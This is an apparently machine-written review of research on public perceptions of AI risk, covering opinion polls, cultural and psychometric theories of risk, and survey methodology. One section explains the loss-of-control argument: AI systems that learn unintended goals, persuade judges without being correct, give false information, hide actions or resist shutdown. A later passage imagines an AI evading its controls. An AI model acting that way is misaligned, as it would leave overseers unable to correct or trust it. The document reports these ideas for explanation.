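# Public perceptions of AI risk and how cultural framing shapes which arguments people find credible

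## The question and the terms it needs

Research on public perceptions of AI risk examines what people outside the field of artificial intelligence believe about AI's dangers, and why. Pollsters, academics and advocacy groups contribute to this research, and the literature is young. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) covers 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published since 2011, more than half of them in 2023 or 2024.

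People often give answers about AI risk that are hard to reconcile. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

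Several explanations fit those figures. Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argued that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. But a respondent who answers "likely" may be unsure of that answer, expect the event far in the future, or think voting could not affect it. One question about likelihood and another about priorities are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

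### Which AI, and which dangers

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks, including systems that do not yet exist. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) uses the related term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for machines at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks. "Superintelligence" usually means a system that outperforms humans at nearly all of them. Surveys seldom make such distinctions. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues collected, the largest group (99) dealt with AI in general, and AGI hardly appeared in the empirical work. So a respondent who reads the word "AI" in a questionnaire may be thinking of a chatbot, a self-driving lorry or a film robot.

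Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. This includes a world where people survive but AI systems stay in control. Immediate harms are the damage AI does now or soon, such as job loss, biased decisions, deepfakes (convincing faked images, audio or video) and harm to children. Some dangers fall between the two. Even a quite unintelligent AI system could kill millions if it malfunctioned inside a nuclear launch chain, though it would not necessarily end humanity.

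Ordinary people do not keep these categories apart, and have no reason to. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), the Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch says his main worry about AI is job loss, including his own. He also brings up *The Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody.

### Two accounts of the danger

The best-known public statement of the existential worry is one sentence long. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind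 and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. AI professors from Chinese universities signed, as did specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, but Meta's leaders did not. CAIS added in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that the world must also address the harms AI already causes. The one-sentence statement gives no probability and recommends no particular policy, which helps to explain how people with very different views could sign it.

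The main argument behind the statement starts from the fact that developers train these systems and cannot fully predict what behaviour the training will produce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes two ways a system can end up with goals its makers did not intend. The goal may be a poor stand-in for what people wanted. In one experiment, feedback from human judges made systems better at convincing the judges that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. The system may also learn the wrong lesson. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. A far more capable system with a wrong goal might give false information, hide what it was doing or resist shutdown, because being corrected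 would stop it from reaching that goal. For people to lose control, the system would have to be able to defeat human oversight, tend to use that ability, and be deployed with the access and permissions to do so. In the most extreme case, people could never regain control.

Critics answer that this is speculation, and that it hides damage already under way. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 reply to the CAIS statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that species die out when another species takes their resources, hunts them or changes their environment, not simply because it is cleverer. AI does none of these things on its own, they write, and it depends on people for power, chips and repair. To do without people it would need a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories, and each step towards that would give people a chance to intervene. They also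 argue that because governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers have limited time, making extinction a global priority takes attention away from surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers. They grant that extinction by AI is possible and that some research on it should continue.

Three of the four people who wrote that essay belong to Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio also works, so the dispute is not between insiders and outsiders.

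Much of it depends on how small a probability one may ignore. Price, a philosopher, holds that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the figure nearer one in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, he proposes the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a crude upper limit. Richards and colleagues compare this sort of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of hell makes belief in God prudent however doubtful God's existence is. If the possible loss is infinite, any probability above zero outweighs every other concern, and nobody sets priorities that way. Price answers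 a similar objection by saying that the probabilities of disaster people in the field actually put forward are far from tiny.

He is right that the infinite-cost objection has little force against an estimate of, say, one in twenty, but the critics have a stronger case when they question where such estimates come from. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to support them. They note that risk analysts usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability, and that nobody can test the probability of an event of this kind. They read only journal literature, though by their own account blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI agents, concludes more moderately that the scenarios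 have weak plausibility but still justify continued monitoring.

The claim that talk of extinction crowds out concern for present harms is about how audiences react, so researchers can test it on them.

### What the studies measure

A person can take four separate positions on a danger such as extinction by AI, and studies often report one as if it were another.

Perceived likelihood is how probable a person thinks an outcome is, and perceived severity is how bad they think it would be. The Argument's 27% is a measure of perceived likelihood. Severity seems hardly worth asking about for extinction, but it matters a great deal for outcomes such as mass unemployment or a world that machines manage. Many polls instead ask how concerned people are, which mixes likelihood with severity, and this mixture is called perceived risk. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*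 (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, nearly three times the share of voters who called extinction likely a few months earlier. The two results need not conflict, because anyone who follows Price's rule will be concerned about a catastrophe they think improbable.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among those a person cares about, and it shifts with how the question is asked. Gallup regularly asks an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026), so AI registers only if it comes to mind unprompted. Other firms give respondents a list of issues. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked 39 issues in January 2026, and AI came 29th, although it had gained more importance over the year than any other.

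The US midterm elections of November 2026 produced a sharper contrast. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor. Much of the gap is probably because a voter can have several major factors but only one decisive reason. The figures also concern different things, AI and the data centres that may be built near voters' homes. The side against development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests that November.

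The fourth thing is support for a policy, which can be high even when salience is close to zero. When Buchanan's respondents were asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres in the same group as health insurers and drug makers. Support for a policy also doesn't show which danger a person has in mind. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,064 American adults, commissioned by Politico, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, another 20% saw a significant risk of it, and 48% favoured a pause in development. Some of that 48% must have seen at most a moderate risk of destruction, and they may have wanted a pause as a precaution or to protect jobs.

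Biały and colleagues found that researchers use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" more or less interchangeably. But acceptance, for instance, means willingness to use AI, and someone can use a chatbot every day while expecting future systems to be disastrous.

An argument's credibility also needs to be separated from its persuasiveness. Credibility is how sound or compelling a person judges the argument to be, and researchers measure it by asking for a rating. Persuasion is a measured change in belief after someone encounters the argument. Researchers detect it by asking the same question before and after, or by showing the argument to a random half of the sample and comparing the two halves' answers. An argument can be credible without being persuasive, or persuasive without being credible. A reader who already expects catastrophe may give the loss-of-control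 argument the highest rating without changing their belief. Another may find it far-fetched but still raise their estimate of the risk from zero to 1% because they had never considered the possibility. A campaign that chooses messages by their ratings may therefore end up with ones that appeal to people who already agree.

People also judge an argument by who makes it. Price wrote in response to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology firms. A *Washington Post* article a week later traced the worry to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". These remarks concern the standing and motives of the people making the argument, not its steps. CAIS also relied on standing when it publicised its Turing Award winners and textbook writers. Judging this way is sensible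 for a reader who cannot check the steps, but it gives no clear answer when major figures disagree, as Price concedes they do.

### Frames, cultures and a claim in three parts

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some of its features and leaves out others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton regard AI as a "normal" technology, much like electricity. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard, they object to visions of the future that "treat it akin to a separate species". The comparison to electricity brings to mind slow adoption, safety codes and occasional fires, but not a technology with aims of its own. Comparing AI to a rival species does suggest such aims, but leaves out the companies that build and sell it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the first frame in its title and disputes, among other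 things, that one can set "speculative" risks apart and give them low priority. The CAIS sentence frames AI by listing it with pandemics and nuclear war, dangers that governments already accept as their responsibility.

Culture is a looser term that covers countries, political parties, professions and online communities. These groups overlap and change at different speeds. A national tradition may take generations to shift. In the United States, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% in three years, while the share of conservatives stayed the same, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

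The idea that culture shapes which arguments about AI people find credible contains three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

One claim is that groups differ in what they fear. Surveys can establish this if the question means the same thing to each group. They are much less able to show why groups differ, since two countries with different traditions will also differ in wealth, news coverage and experience of AI. The evidence is also uneven. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28.3% concerned the United States and only 10.4% compared several countries.

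Another claim is that presentation changes what people accept. This claim is more about the wording than the group reading it, and the right test is an experiment that randomly assigns people to read different versions. About one in eight of the reviewed studies used a survey experiment of any sort. Even a clean result from such a study does not show whether the effect lasts beyond the questionnaire.

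The boldest claim is that vocabulary limits what people can conceive. Communities that discuss AI risk online have their own terms, such as "p(doom)", an informal name for a person's estimated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Linguistic relativity is the thesis that the language people use affects how they think. In its strong form, people without such terms cannot form the thoughts behind them, and in its weak form they can do so only with difficulty. Surveys are a poor test of this claim because a group that never mentions loss of control may lack the concept, or may understand it and think it silly. Theusch, the truck driver, had seen the film and needed no technical term to raise the idea of machines turning on people.

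## Why groups may fear different dangers

Researchers developed the main theories of why groups fear different dangers by studying disputes over nuclear power, pollution and guns. Anyone using these theories to predict which groups will fear job loss from AI and which will fear machines that escape human control has to reason by analogy.

### Dread and the unknown

The American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues focused on the dangers themselves. They asked experts, students and members of two civic organisations to rate thirty technologies and activities on nine characteristics, including whether people choose the risk, whether they can control it and whether it could kill many at once. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on every undesirable characteristic. Researchers call this approach the psychometric paradigm, and Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) is its best-known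 statement.

The ratings tended to rise and fall together in two groups, listed in the course notes for Sacramento State's *Honors 101*. The first is dread, which is high for dangers that kill, strike many people at once, fall unfairly, threaten future generations, keep growing and leave people no choice about facing them. The second is the unknown, which is high for dangers that are new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power is the standard example of high dread, and genetically engineered food is the standard example of the unknown. X-rays rank low on dread, and bees rank low on the unknown.

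Extinction caused by advanced AI would rank high on nearly all of these traits, so the paradigm predicts that even people who think it improbable will fear it strongly. This may partly explain why far more Americans say they are concerned about the threat to human survival than say extinction is likely. Job loss is more familiar and rarely fatal, so it should arouse less dread, though people may still think it much more probable than extinction.

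The paradigm helps explain why some dangers frighten people more than others, but it explains less well why groups disagree. The four groups rated the characteristics of the thirty hazards quite similarly. The theory can explain a group difference only if groups see different traits in the same thing. A programmer who chooses to use a chatbot every day may find AI familiar and voluntary, while a warehouse worker whose employer brings in an AI system to set the shifts may find it neither.

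### Whom a danger blames

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people notice the dangers that support their idea of how society should work. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, quotes their claim that each way of life "has its own typical risk portfolio".

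Cultural theory sorts ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on one another, and "grid" is how much rank and fixed roles determine what a person may do. Individualists are low on both. Egalitarians have strong group ties but reject rank. Hierarchists have strong group ties and accept rank, and fatalists live under fixed roles without a group to support them.

Once people agree that an activity is dangerous, they can restrict it and blame those who do it, so beliefs about danger affect who holds power. Egalitarians distrust commerce as a source of inequality and readily believe that industry poisons rivers. Individualists favor free markets and doubt this claim because accepting it would justify regulation. Hierarchists also doubt it because it would reflect badly on people in authority. Douglas and Wildavsky concluded that disputes about risk are part of an "ongoing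 debate about the ideal society".

The theory gives fairly clear predictions about the immediate harms of AI. Egalitarians should worry about biased decisions and about companies growing rich while workers lose their jobs. Individualists should play these harms down. Hierarchists might worry more about deepfakes that undermine courts, police and elections.

The fear of extinction from AI is harder to match to a particular group. The warning implies that powerful companies are reckless, which should appeal to egalitarians, but some of the loudest warnings come from the heads of those companies and make their products sound immensely powerful. An individualist might reject the warning as an excuse for regulation, or accept it out of fear that a few firms or a government will control everyone else. Because the theory fits either response, it can't do much to predict which one people will have.

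Kahan also objects to how Douglas and Wildavsky explained beliefs by their role in sustaining a way of life, as if a group could arrange for its members to think whatever helps it survive. Social scientists distrust such explanations because they treat a group as an agent. The beliefs must arise through some process in individual minds, which Kahan tries to identify in his own work.

### Worldviews and the cost of disagreeing with friends

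Kahan calls his version cultural cognition. It needed a measure of cultural worldview, a person's general view of how society should be ordered. Earlier questionnaires, beginning with Karl Dake's work on surveys from San Francisco and Oakland, scored each worldview separately. The same respondent could therefore come out as both strongly hierarchist and strongly egalitarian, and no one could predict which dangers that person would fear. Kahan's team used two continuous scales, one from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. Respondents say how much they agree with statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" or "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country."

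The main mechanism is identity-protective cognition, in which people unconsciously match their factual beliefs to those of others who share their values. They do this because they get friendship, status and self-respect from their groups, and disagreeing with the group puts these at risk.

Kahan's best evidence concerns the "white male effect", the finding in American surveys that white men rate many dangers as smaller than women and minorities do. Kahan and his collaborators studied a national sample of 1,800 people and found that extreme scepticism among hierarchical white men accounted for the gap on environmental risks. The race difference persisted when they controlled for income, education and ideology, but disappeared once they controlled for hierarchical and individualist values. Kahan's explanation is that men who gain status from authority in industry and government have the most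 to lose if people come to see industry as dangerous.

Some statements on the worldview scales are nearly political opinions. A person who agrees that government regulation is a waste of money has already partly answered a question about whether industry needs more regulation. This overlap may explain part of the correlation between worldviews and fears about industry.

### An unfamiliar technology

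Most surveys reach people who have already heard the arguments and learned which side their friends are on. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, instead asked Americans about nanotechnology, which makes materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. Of their respondents, 81% had heard little or nothing of it.

The experiment ran online from 14 to 28 December 2006 with 1,862 adults. About 1,500 of them read only a neutral definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better medicines and cheaper energy, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in the particles. Everyone then answered on a four-point scale whether the risks outweighed the benefits or the reverse.

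Without the extra paragraphs, people with different worldviews gave much the same answers. With them, hierarchical individualists moved 0.16 points towards benefit (from 2.65 to 2.81), while egalitarian communitarians moved 0.16 points towards risk (from 2.73 to 2.57). The average for the whole sample hardly changed, so a poll that reported only the average would not have shown the split.

Those movements are small and depend on few people. The researchers split 350 informed respondents into four cultural types, averaging fewer than 90 each, and used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance in the predicted direction. Kahan later presented the result more dramatically. Without information, 61% of each type saw more benefit than risk, while with information 86% of one type and 23% of the other did. These percentages come from a statistical simulation, not a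 count of respondents' answers.

The same data weaken the common inference that learning about a technology reassures people. Among people who already knew something about nanotechnology, 81% expected more benefit than risk, compared with 47% of the rest. But the people who knew about it were also less worried about guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease, and knowledge of nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who worry little about technology are also more likely to read about it. For the same reason, a finding that regular chatbot users worry less about AI would not by itself show that using chatbots reassures people.

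Cultural cognition therefore predicts that opinion on AI will divide as people hear more about it, even if what they hear is balanced. A follow-up experiment suggests that the messenger matters more than the message. Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, recruited about 1,600 adults between June and August 2007. Half of them helped to test the arguments without named speakers. The other half read the same arguments from invented university policy experts, whose photographs and book titles hinted at their values. One had written *The War on American Manhood* and another *People Before Profit!*

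When an egalitarian expert wanted to suspend nanotechnology and a hierarchical expert wanted to continue it, egalitarian and hierarchical readers disagreed more about it. When the experts switched sides, egalitarian readers became more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchical readers. When each kind of expert was equally likely to argue either side, the gap between the two groups of readers nearly disappeared.

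### How much do worldviews explain?

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has argued that worldviews account for only a small part of the differences in what people fear. The second nanotechnology study contains evidence for his view. After Braman and colleagues controlled for age, income, party, general fear of environmental risks and other factors, each of the two worldview scales explained less than 0.25% of the differences between respondents. General fear of environmental risks explained about 7%.

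Slovic, who worked on these studies, said in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology* that gut reactions mattered more than any other factor.

Defenders can answer that worldviews work partly through those gut reactions. If egalitarian values make someone afraid of pollution, and that fear affects their view of nanotechnology, an analysis that holds the fear constant will hide the influence of the values. They can also say that a factor may explain little about people's current views but still influence how those views change. In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues reported that gut reactions explained the most, but that people who received information still divided by values. Both replies are reasonable, but they also make the theory harder to refute.

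Sjöberg and others raised a separate problem about measurement. When researchers translated Dake's statements into Swedish or Portuguese, the scales became unreliable and no longer predicted what people feared. Kahan suspects that his own scales would fail in the same way, and he sees no reason a Swede should interpret an American remark about welfare cheats as an American does. His solution of writing new statements for each country is sensible, but it means his American scales cannot show why one country fears AI more than another.

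The evidence that people interpret new information to fit their group's views has also been inconsistent. In the first nanotechnology experiment, information moved liberals towards seeing risk and conservatives towards seeing benefit, so the two groups swapped positions. It also widened the gap between hierarchists and egalitarians, though this effect fell just short of statistical significance. The second experiment used unattributed arguments instead of a neutral description. Liberals and conservatives moved slightly in the same direction, and the gap between hierarchists and egalitarians barely grew. Only the division between individualists and communitarians appeared clearly in both experiments. Earlier opinion polls that questioned the same people before and after giving them information found much weaker effects. Braman and colleagues attribute this to respondents wanting to seem open-minded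 when asked twice.

Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for the wider idea that people reason towards the conclusion they would like to reach. Attempts to repeat its classic experiments have had mixed results, and in some of them opposed groups changed their views in the same direction when they saw the same evidence.

### Different trust, normal reasoning

People can also move apart without bending anything. They may simply disagree about how far to trust whoever is speaking.

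Suppose that three readers each think there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and all hear the heads of AI companies warn of one. What each reader should conclude depends on how many times more likely they think company heads are to say this if the danger is real than if it isn't. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating, is easiest to apply with odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and the reader multiplies those odds by that ratio.

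| What the reader thinks of the warning | Times as likely if the danger is real | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosses seldom run down their own product unless they mean it | 4 | 4 to 19 | about 17% |
| They would say this either way | 1 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Bosses who meant it would stop building, so this is probably advertising | 0.5 | 0.5 to 19 | about 2.6% |

The readers started in the same place, heard the same words and made no mistake in reasoning, but the first now thinks a catastrophe more than six times as likely as the third does. A second warning would widen the gap. If all three treated it as fresh evidence and judged it as they judged the first, the first reader would go to about 46% and the third to 1.3%. (They probably shouldn't treat it as fresh, since company heads listen to each other.)

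The third reader has the familiar suspicion that talk of all-powerful machines benefits the firms that sell them. This suspicion could come from a worldview, but it could also come from experience with advertising or from being lied to by an employer.

This explanation fits the second nanotechnology experiment well. Braman and colleagues suggest that readers assumed an expert with similar values knew more than the readers themselves, and it is reasonable to follow a better-informed person one trusts. Shared values are a fair reason for trust when the question is whether a benefit is worth a risk, because the expert probably cares about the same things as the reader. The first experiment is harder to explain this way because its two paragraphs named no speaker, but readers may already have had opinions about how often people who worry about new technologies turn out to be right.

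The two explanations differ over when people decide how much to trust a source. If people reason normally, they judge the source before they know its message, and they keep that judgment even when the message is unwelcome. If they are protecting their identity, they trust the source less after hearing an unwelcome conclusion. Researchers could separate the two by asking people to rate company heads, academics and campaigners before revealing what each one says about AI. In the nanotechnology study, readers saw the expert and the argument together, so the results fit either explanation.

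Readers doubt a danger for different reasons, which affects what will persuade them. Someone who distrusts company heads for good reasons may change their mind on hearing from a person with no commercial interest, but someone protecting their standing among friends will need to see that people like them can accept that the danger is real and still belong.

### How warnings travel

The three readers in the example heard the same warning, but in practice people seldom do. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) asked why some events that experts think minor cause enormous alarm while large dangers cause almost none. They compared society to a chain of radio relays. Scientists, officials, journalists, campaign groups and friends each receive signals about a danger, drop some, strengthen others and pass on the result. Alarm can grow as the information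 travels and again as people respond to it.

Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident ruined the plant's owner financially, brought in stricter rules and hardened opposition to nuclear power. Conversely, many people pay little attention to serious risks such as smoking or radon gas in their homes.

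People react more to what an event seems to reveal about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value, than to the damage it does. A train wreck may kill many people but cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains. A small accident in a genetics laboratory can cause great alarm if people take it to mean that nobody is in control. They add that the public may conclude that managers are hiding something when an official resigns on grounds of conscience, or that experts don't understand the hazard when scientists dispute a study.

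The framework predicts that a minor incident in which an AI system evades its controls could alarm people more than a far more damaging failure of ordinary software, and that a researcher who quits a laboratory in protest will make an impression. It also predicts that groups will differ, since people check their impressions with friends and colleagues who tend to share their outlook. Trust in the source matters too. People may listen to an independent scientist or a group of Nobel laureates when they would not listen to a press release from the nuclear industry. Both prizewinning scientists and company heads signed the CAIS statement on extinction risk, so some readers could see it as a warning from independent experts and others as a message from industry.

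The weakness of the social amplification of risk framework is that it can describe almost any outcome after the event. Researchers can attribute panic to an amplified signal and indifference to a weakened one. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged this limit, calling their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and leaving open whether a full theory would ever predict particular reactions. Some parts of the framework have experimental support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study in which a message about a controversial subject conveyed more risk as it passed along a chain of people.

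### Two studies of AI

Two studies have looked for this kind of structure in American opinion about AI. Neither used a worldview scale, so both test cultural theory only indirectly.

In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) analysed answers that the Pew Research Center had collected from 5,255 adults between 12 and 18 August 2024. They used latent class analysis, a method for finding hidden groups of people who answer questions in similar ways. Six of the nine questions asked about concern over bias, impersonation, misuse of personal data, inaccurate information, job loss and weaker human connection. The other three covered excitement or concern about AI in general, trust in AI for important decisions, and regulation. None asked about extinction, so the results concern immediate harms.

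Rafe and colleagues found four profiles of attitudes toward AI: Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%), Extreme Alarm (29.1%), Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) and AI Ambivalent (10.6%). The groups most worried about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers as more serious problems where they lived. The researchers take this as support for cultural theory, because it suggests that fears in different areas have a common source.

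That reading is doubtful. Douglas and Wildavsky said that a way of life leads people to notice some dangers and overlook others, so their theory doesn't predict that someone would find everything alarming. General anxiety or a habit of picking the strongest answer would explain the pattern just as well. Three of the profiles differ mainly in whether their members usually ticked "somewhat", "very" or "extremely" concerned, which looks more like different levels of worry than separate outlooks.

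Trust in AI might explain differences that the researchers attribute to worldviews. They argue that it does on one question, whether AI drives better than people, but their figures only partly fit that explanation. The Ambivalent group trusted AI most and rated its driving highest. The Moderate Skeptics rated its driving lowest, yet only 46% of them distrusted AI, compared with 68% of the Pragmatists and 79% of those in Extreme Alarm, who gave AI drivers the second-highest rating. Trust was also one of the nine questions that defined the groups, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of the others. In addition, the question was about trust in AI, while the example of the three readers depends on trust in the people who talk about it.

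Age, sex, race, income, ideology and party together barely predicted which profile a person belonged to, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit where 0 means no help) of 0.025. Men had almost twice the odds of women of being in the least worried group, and Black respondents had 40% higher odds than white respondents of being in Extreme Alarm. Both differences are in the same direction as the white male effect, but without a measure of hierarchy, we can't tell whether Kahan's explanation of that effect applies here.

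The other study, *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024), uses older data, from a Morning Consult survey of 2,105 American adults conducted from 8 to 10 September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. It applies cultural consensus theory, in which researchers infer that people share a set of beliefs if many of them agree across many questions. The researchers then use the pattern of agreement to estimate what those beliefs are and how well each person knows them. Gürkan and Suchow's version also estimates how many distinct sets of shared beliefs there are.

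One study found four sets of views about AI, shared by 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. The groups disagreed most about whether it was responsible to use AI to automate manufacturing jobs. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is more favourable, they scored 0.18, 0.75, 0.02 and 0.94. Three of the four groups were strongly concerned that AI makes decisions in ways nobody can see. Age, sex and place of residence did not clearly predict which group a person belonged to.

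A "culture" in this sense is a pattern of agreement, and its members need not know each other or share any values beyond the questionnaire. The two smallest groups may not be cultures even in this sense. On each of the five most disputed items, which range from factory jobs to trust in universities, one group scored below 0.05 and the other above 0.85. Some of these people may be consistently pessimistic or optimistic about AI, and others may have marked the same end of the scale regardless of the question.

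## Opinion polls and the wording of the question

The way people use an answer scale matters even more in ordinary opinion polls, where a headline often depends on a single question. Between May and October 2026, four pollsters asked Americans whether AI might wipe out humanity. The share who feared this ranged from 17% to 73%, depending on the poll and which answers are counted. Most of that spread comes from the wording of the questions and answers, since chance can explain only a few points.

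### From a sample to a percentage

Pollsters can generalise most safely from a random sample. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut draws its samples by telephone. For a May 2026 poll, its live interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers and spoke English or Spanish, as the respondent preferred (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Other firms keep a probability panel, a group of people recruited at random to answer surveys regularly. ABC News and the Washington Post use one that belongs to the polling company Ipsos.

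An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up, usually for small rewards. It is cheaper and faster, but nobody knows what chance any given adult had of joining, and some respondents click through without reading. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours caution in deploying AI, reports on 1,007 likely voters reached through web panels over two days in June. The institute adjusted the results partly by whether people had passed attention checks, which are questions that catch careless respondents. Carelessness matters for a subject like extinction because if one respondent in ten picks at random from five options, those answers alone give every option two percentage points, including the most alarming one.

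No sample matches the country exactly, so pollsters weight it, counting some respondents more heavily than others. AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, weights by age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 vote. For example, if people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, the pollster counts each of them twice and everyone else about 0.89 times. If 50% of the respondents under 30 and 30% of the rest expect AI to cause a catastrophe, the raw result is 32% and the weighted result is 34%.

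Weighting makes a poll less precise, because the result depends more on a few people. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. In the example it is the average of the squared weights, 0.1 × 2² + 0.9 × 0.89², or about 1.11, so 1,000 weighted interviews are about as precise as 900 from a perfect random sample.

The margin of error includes this loss of precision. For a result near 50%, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(design effect × 0.25 ÷ sample size), and the range from one margin below the result to one margin above it should contain the true figure 95 times in 100. The survey of 1,330 adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had a design effect of 1.68, which gives a margin of 3.5 points, compared with 2.7 without the design effect. For a question that only half the sample answers, the margin grows to about 5 points.

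The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from random sampling. Ipsos (2026) printed a warning beside the margin for its April poll: "Sampling error is not the only cause of differences in polls." Weighting can't correct for a difference that the pollster never measured. For instance, people who join online panels may be more at ease with computers than others of the same age and education, and that could well affect what they think of AI. The formula for the margin also assumes a random sample, which an opt-in panel isn't, so the margin on such a poll is at best a rough guide.

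### Four questions about human survival

The table shows the four polls. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos results come from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and the dates and sample for the Quinnipiac poll come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. The London firm Public First carried out the Politico poll. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds the share of that poll's respondents who saw little or no risk.

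| Poll | Who answered | What they judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, from Jain | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May to 3 June | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | Likely 27% |
| Politico/Public First, from The Blaze and Landymore | 2,064 adults, online, 13 to 15 September | The risk of AI destroying humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
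| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, 24 to 27 September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, from The Pulse of NH | 2,545 adults on a probability panel, 9 to 13 October | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High 33% |

The Politico poll alone can support three different headline figures. Counting only "almost certain" answers gives 17%, adding "significant" gives 37%, and adding "moderate" gives 63%. Landymore gets a "majority" who are "terrified" only by including the 26% who chose "moderate", which seems a stretch.

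The results are much closer if one counts only the stronger answers in each poll. In September 38% were very concerned and 37% saw at least a significant risk, and in October 33% saw a high risk. About a third of American adults therefore pick one of the stronger answers when a pollster raises the subject, though this grouping was made after seeing the figures, and "significant" and "high" have no fixed meaning. The ABC figure may also combine two answers, since 聯合新聞網's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, a Taiwanese account of the same poll, reports that about a third of Americans rate the risk "high or very high".

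The Argument's figure of 27% is six points below ABC's, a larger gap than sampling error would usually produce. The word "likely" may be one reason. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Someone who put it at exactly 10% would probably tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned and tell ABC that the risk was high, but they ought to tell The Argument that extinction was not likely. The same person would therefore count as alarmed in two of the polls but not in the third.

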